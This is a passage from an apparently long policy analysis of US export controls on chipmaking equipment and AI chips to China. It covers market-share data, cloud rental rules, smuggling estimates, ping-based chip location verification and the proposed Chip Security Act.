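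The data also don't record where each sale took place, so they can't show how much of China's own demand Chinese companies meet. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value but 9.6% of what customers in China bought, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost entirely at home, their global share is roughly their share of Chinese purchases multiplied by China's share of world demand, so it can rise simply because China is building more factories.

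Citing a Chinese research firm, Lee (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *ETNews* that Chinese tools accounted for about 23% of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment in 2025, and 35% of the tools installed in their factories. Silverado (2026), a policy group, estimates that China accounted for about 37% of the global tool market that year. Multiplying 23% by 37% gives Chinese tools a global share of about 8.5%, which fits well with Feldgoise and Dohmen's figures.

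The 35% figure is harder to interpret. Lee describes it as a share of equipment already in place, up from 25% a year earlier. Such a large jump would be surprising if the figure covered all the machines China has accumulated over decades, so it may cover only those installed that year. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) can be read either way. If the figure is a count of machines, it would also be higher than the share of spending, because Chinese factories still import the most expensive machines.

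The measures differ widely for lithography. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) puts the domestic share of China's lithography tools at 18%, but says that most of the domestic machines are low-end or for packaging. That figure is compatible with Chinese firms' 0.2% share of worldwide lithography revenue only if their machines are very cheap or the two sources define lithography differently.

Chinese toolmakers have a tiny share of lithography sales, but Chinese factories have imported many immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, but immersion DUV machines can make 7-nanometer chips by printing a layer in several passes, at a higher cost. ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion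 DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports an estimate that about 270 of China's ASML machines can make 7-nanometer chips.

China has begun to produce such machines itself. ifeng reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai started in July 2026 and plans to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Chinese factories still have to test the new machines on their production lines.

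Forecasts for more advanced lithography vary widely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects China to have advanced machines by 2030, while Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, says a Chinese EUV machine is about 15 years away. As ifeng points out, Huang did not specify EUV, so the two forecasts may differ less than they seem to. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate over controls.

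### Have controls slowed China or helped its toolmakers?

Feldgoise and Dohmen wrote in 2024 that export controls had slowed Huawei, and in 2025 that controls had accelerated China's push to make its own chipmaking tools. These views are compatible, because a rule that stops a Chinese factory from buying an American machine hurts the factory but gives a Chinese toolmaker a customer. The dispute is about how much the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers, and whether China would have made the same progress anyway.

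Critics of the controls argue that they encourage Chinese factories to remove American tools from their production lines, which deprives US toolmakers of money for research. A 2024 report republished by The Republic of Agora calls this "design-out". Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* cites Chinese industry insiders who say the restrictions sped up the growth of domestic toolmakers so much that the market is now overcrowded.

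The timing offers some support for this. China's share of the CMP market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the United States imposed broad export controls on chipmaking tools, though one company accounted for nearly all of that. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that the number of Chinese toolmakers in the world's top 20 rose from one in 2022 to three in 2025.

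China's push to make its own chipmaking tools may be starting to hurt foreign suppliers. Five big Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, as Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*. But China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado, so it was buying more Chinese tools while still buying foreign ones.

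CSIS makes the best case against crediting export controls with China's progress in chipmaking tools. China adopted its goals for replacing foreign tools well before the controls. A 2015 plan called for China to make its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without US export controls to spur it. CSIS thinks the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does.

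Export controls can also hold Chinese toolmakers back, since they have cut them off from American components and expertise since 2022. CSIS suggests that this may explain the slower growth in research spending, but acknowledges that Chinese factories may instead have put off buying domestic tools because they were stockpiling foreign ones.

CSIS accepts that controls made Chinese leaders and companies want domestic tools more, and there is good evidence for this. There is much weaker evidence that controls improved Chinese tools or sped up their improvement. CSIS's data end before the large gains of 2025, which might have changed its assessment. But Lee reports that a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment also pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers, which is another possible cause of those gains.

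Comparing Chinese factories that can't buy American tools with similar ones that still can would be more informative. If the restricted factories switched to Chinese tools much faster, controls were probably responsible. This would require purchase records by factory, type of tool and year, which neither the Explorer nor the database behind it provides. Even then, the result could be unclear, because factories that can still buy American tools may switch for fear of future controls. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, when it faced no significant US controls, and had more than 800 people working on the effort full time.

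The most useful evidence of whether Chinese tools can support advanced AI chips would be the yield of 7-nanometer production lines that rely mainly on Chinese machines, since purchases alone wouldn't show this. Feldgoise and Dohmen expect controls to push factories and toolmakers to develop machines together, which should raise yields. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds that leading Chinese toolmakers have early machines capable of 7-nanometer work but still lack the close feedback from factories needed to make those machines reliable.

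## What export controls should cover and how to enforce them

China can't yet make enough good AI chips, so access to American ones matters a great deal. Feldgoise and his co-authors have mostly set out options for which kinds of access the United States should restrict and pointed to side effects. But they have recommended a way to enforce the restrictions, which is to check where exported chips are by timing signals sent to them.

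### Renting chips through the cloud

Export controls traditionally govern the movement of goods, but a Chinese company that rents processors in a Malaysian data center gets their computing power without importing anything. In 2023 Feldgoise worked on two papers about this gap, which CSET published with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. According to CSET, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* describes one way to stop Chinese customers from using controlled chips remotely, and the advantages and drawbacks of doing so. The sequel is about cutting off only the cloud services that support China's military, security or intelligence work.

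A rule based on the type of chip is easier to apply because a cloud company knows what hardware it rents out, but the rule would also cut off a Chinese hospital or game studio. A rule based on the customer's purpose would spare them, but the cloud company would have to find out what each customer is computing, and a customer with military ties could lie or rent through a front company.

Both approaches require cloud companies to know who their customers are. In 2024 Feldgoise and Dohmen commented on a Commerce Department proposal to make American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. They did not favor more regulation in every case. That January, CSET researchers had advised BIS against adopting some of the chip controls it was considering.

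By February 2026, renting had become an easy option for companies that couldn't import chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). BIS's November 2026 rule is closer to the broader of the two approaches from 2023, because it depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, whatever the customer does with the chips. But exporters need a license under this part of the rule only if they know that the chips will give such customers significant computing power, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The rule's effect will therefore depend largely on how carefully companies investigate who owns their customers. Bureaucracy Times also notes that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for its choice of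 the five countries that face extra licensing.

### General-purpose processors and open designs

BIS defines the chips it restricts mainly by performance, so its rules can catch products it didn't mean to restrict. CSET's August 2024 paper *A Growing Yard* finds that the rules were unintentionally catching CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. The title plays on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few technologies.

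Under the October 2023 rules, a chip's score is its peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a license, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's A100 processes 16-bit numbers at up to 312 TFLOPS, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992.

A CPU would need 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits to reach the threshold of 4,800. Ordinary CPU cores are far too slow for that, but designers have been adding circuits for AI arithmetic to each core and putting more cores on each chip. For example, a CPU with 128 cores that each perform 1,024 operations per cycle would cross the threshold at about 2.3 GHz.

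BIS could exempt CPUs or raise the threshold. An exemption would need a careful definition of "CPU", or designers could make an AI chip qualify by adding a few general-purpose cores. A higher threshold would also exclude some AI chips from the controls.

In an early 2024 post, Feldgoise explains RISC-V, another possible target of controls. RISC-V is an instruction set architecture, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Companies own the main rival architectures, but RISC-V is an open standard that anyone can use for free. Some members of Congress worried that it would help China design processors without depending on Western licenses. Export controls would have trouble preventing this because the standard is already public. They could stop Americans from contributing to future versions, but Chinese companies could continue the work without American help. RISC-V also doesn't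 address China's weakness in chip manufacturing.

### Selling AI chips to China

In July 2024, Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan examined the 2022 chip controls in their *Foreign Affairs* article "The Limits of the China Chip Ban". The Biden administration had introduced the controls to keep China from strengthening its AI and its armed forces. Feldgoise and Dohmen had good reason to write about limits, since their research on Huawei found that controls had slowed the company without stopping it.

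*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, makes a similar but broader argument that controls alone can't determine who gets to develop AI, because algorithms adapt, enforcement has gaps and the gray market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. This is a good argument against relying only on chip controls, but not against having them. A country can be better off if its rival has less computing power, even if the rival still makes progress.

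People who want wider controls emphasize how much Chinese AI still depends on American chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter enforcement, argues that every chip sold to an adversary is one fewer for American companies. This argument is persuasive while chips are scarce. The center's claim that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year is much weaker. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is four times as high, although many of those chips relied on foreign parts.

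Newer evidence suggests that Chinese developers want the best American chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) examines the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Chinese AI models. It reports patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China, in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation. The patterns come from the weights' initial values, so they show which hardware generated those values but don't prove that the same hardware trained the models. They also can't show whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

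Supporters of more sales say that China will stay dependent on American technology if it can keep buying it. The current policy partly reflects this idea. BIS reviews license applications case by case for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. The conditions include a cap on sales to China at 50% of US sales, checks on customers and limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that the policy will keep China on American chips, because the policy doesn't seem to have weakened China's effort to replace them.

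China's behavior supports that doubt. About 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* But several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000, so the companies seem more eager to buy the chips than Beijing is to allow it.

Congress may soon limit the administration's choices. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The ban was not yet law in early December, but it will probably become law, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed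 and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The MATCH Act, another of the three bills, is part of the same effort to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment.

In a Reagan Institute survey published the same day, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

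### How many chips smugglers move

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, worth $5–7 billion.

These numbers are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models to estimate it, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that the estimate depends on how much smuggling nobody has detected. The true total is twice what is visible if half of it is hidden, and ten times if 90% is hidden.

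It is much clearer that smuggling happens. US indictments describe smuggling schemes in detail, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

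The Hong Kong stockpile of H200s is larger than the estimated total smuggled over two years. If Beijing let those chips in, catching smuggled H200s would matter less, and enforcement would be most useful for keeping out Blackwell and later chips.

### How timing a signal locates a chip

BIS already looks for smuggling using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and overseas inspections. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen studied how location verification could help. They favor ping-based verification, in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another chip could answer for it.

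No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The reply time therefore limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers, so it can't be in China. If smugglers had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would have taken at least 17 milliseconds. In practice it would take 26 or more, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber and cables rarely follow a straight line. Servers in several places can narrow down the location.

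A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can also cause delays. This is one reason to treat a suspicious result as a lead for investigators instead of proof of smuggling.

CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to reliably tell Singapore from the data centers just across the strait in Malaysia, but enough to tell either from China. A well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Feldgoise acknowledged to Tavenner that ping-based verification has serious limitations. He expects it to raise smugglers' costs and deter some of them, but says nobody can know how many.

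### Pings and physical inspections

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. They also considered inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, but none of these was secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

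They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat pings in any scenario. According to CSET, they concluded that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

A hypothetical example shows why this mix makes sense. Suppose smugglers have taken chips from 5 of 100 data centers. Inspecting 10 at random would find 0.5 cases on average. If pings flagged 8 data centers, including 4 of the 5 real cases, inspectors could visit those 8, find the 4 cases, and learn why the others were false alarms.

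The result is strong evidence for pings if the simulation covers the realistic range of costs and detection rates. The simulated scenarios provide less support than the same number of independent observations would, because a mistaken assumption shared by all of them could affect every result. The most important assumption is probably how often smugglers would defeat the pings, which is hard to estimate before anyone uses them on a large scale. Detections per dollar also don't measure the quality of the evidence. An empty server rack found by an inspector is better evidence than a slow reply to a ping.

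The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which treats pings as a first line of detection and inspections as effective but expensive, best suited to high-risk exports. An earlier IAPS proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of a software scheme at less than $1 million over several years. Even if the true cost were many times higher, it would be tiny compared with the value of the chips smuggled in 2024. BIS would still have to pay people to follow up on the leads, which could be difficult given its staff losses.

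CNAS (2025) also recommended location software, and proposed requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. These notices would help BIS track chips through the long chains of resellers that Feldgoise describes. But smugglers can file false notices, so the notices would probably work best alongside a check on the chips themselves.

### Objections to tracking

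In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

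Nvidia's products are better evidence that at least some tracking is feasible. By December 2025, the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On November 30, 2026, it announced it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. The tool's signed self-reporting works only on Blackwell and newer chips, so it would miss many of the older chips that smugglers have already moved.

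A more serious objection is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might serve an American company's regional customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Pings can't distinguish between these cases. They would still detect chips smuggled into China, but tracking could push more Chinese companies toward renting chips instead, so the government also needs to enforce the new cloud rule.

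Some critics worry that tracking features would make chips less secure or drive away foreign buyers. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would create new openings for attackers, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises doubts about the act's effect on trust in American technology. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained tracking and remote shutdown features (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Buyers in countries that can legally import the best chips matter more here, because theirs are the chips the United States would track.

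The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill doesn't require remote shutdown features, and that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the fear of constant government surveillance fairly well, but it may not reassure foreign buyers who don't want an American company to have the data, and it doesn't address the risk of security flaws.

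### The Chip Security Act

No US law required location verification in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The act is the third of the bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defense bill.

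The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. Companies could comply through pings, on-site inspections or attestations, depending on what the department decides. The final text could differ. A June amendment from Huizenga (2026) would have the department start by assessing possible mechanisms and developing incentives for companies to adopt them.

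Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen also want BIS to let companies choose between methods at first, but only methods that meet all four of their criteria. A company's unsupported statement about where its chips are would probably not qualify, because it would be hard to verify and easy to fake. Inspections could also fail if companies knew when to expect them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, which would give smugglers time to hide the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is reasonable, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced inspections when it writes the detailed rules.
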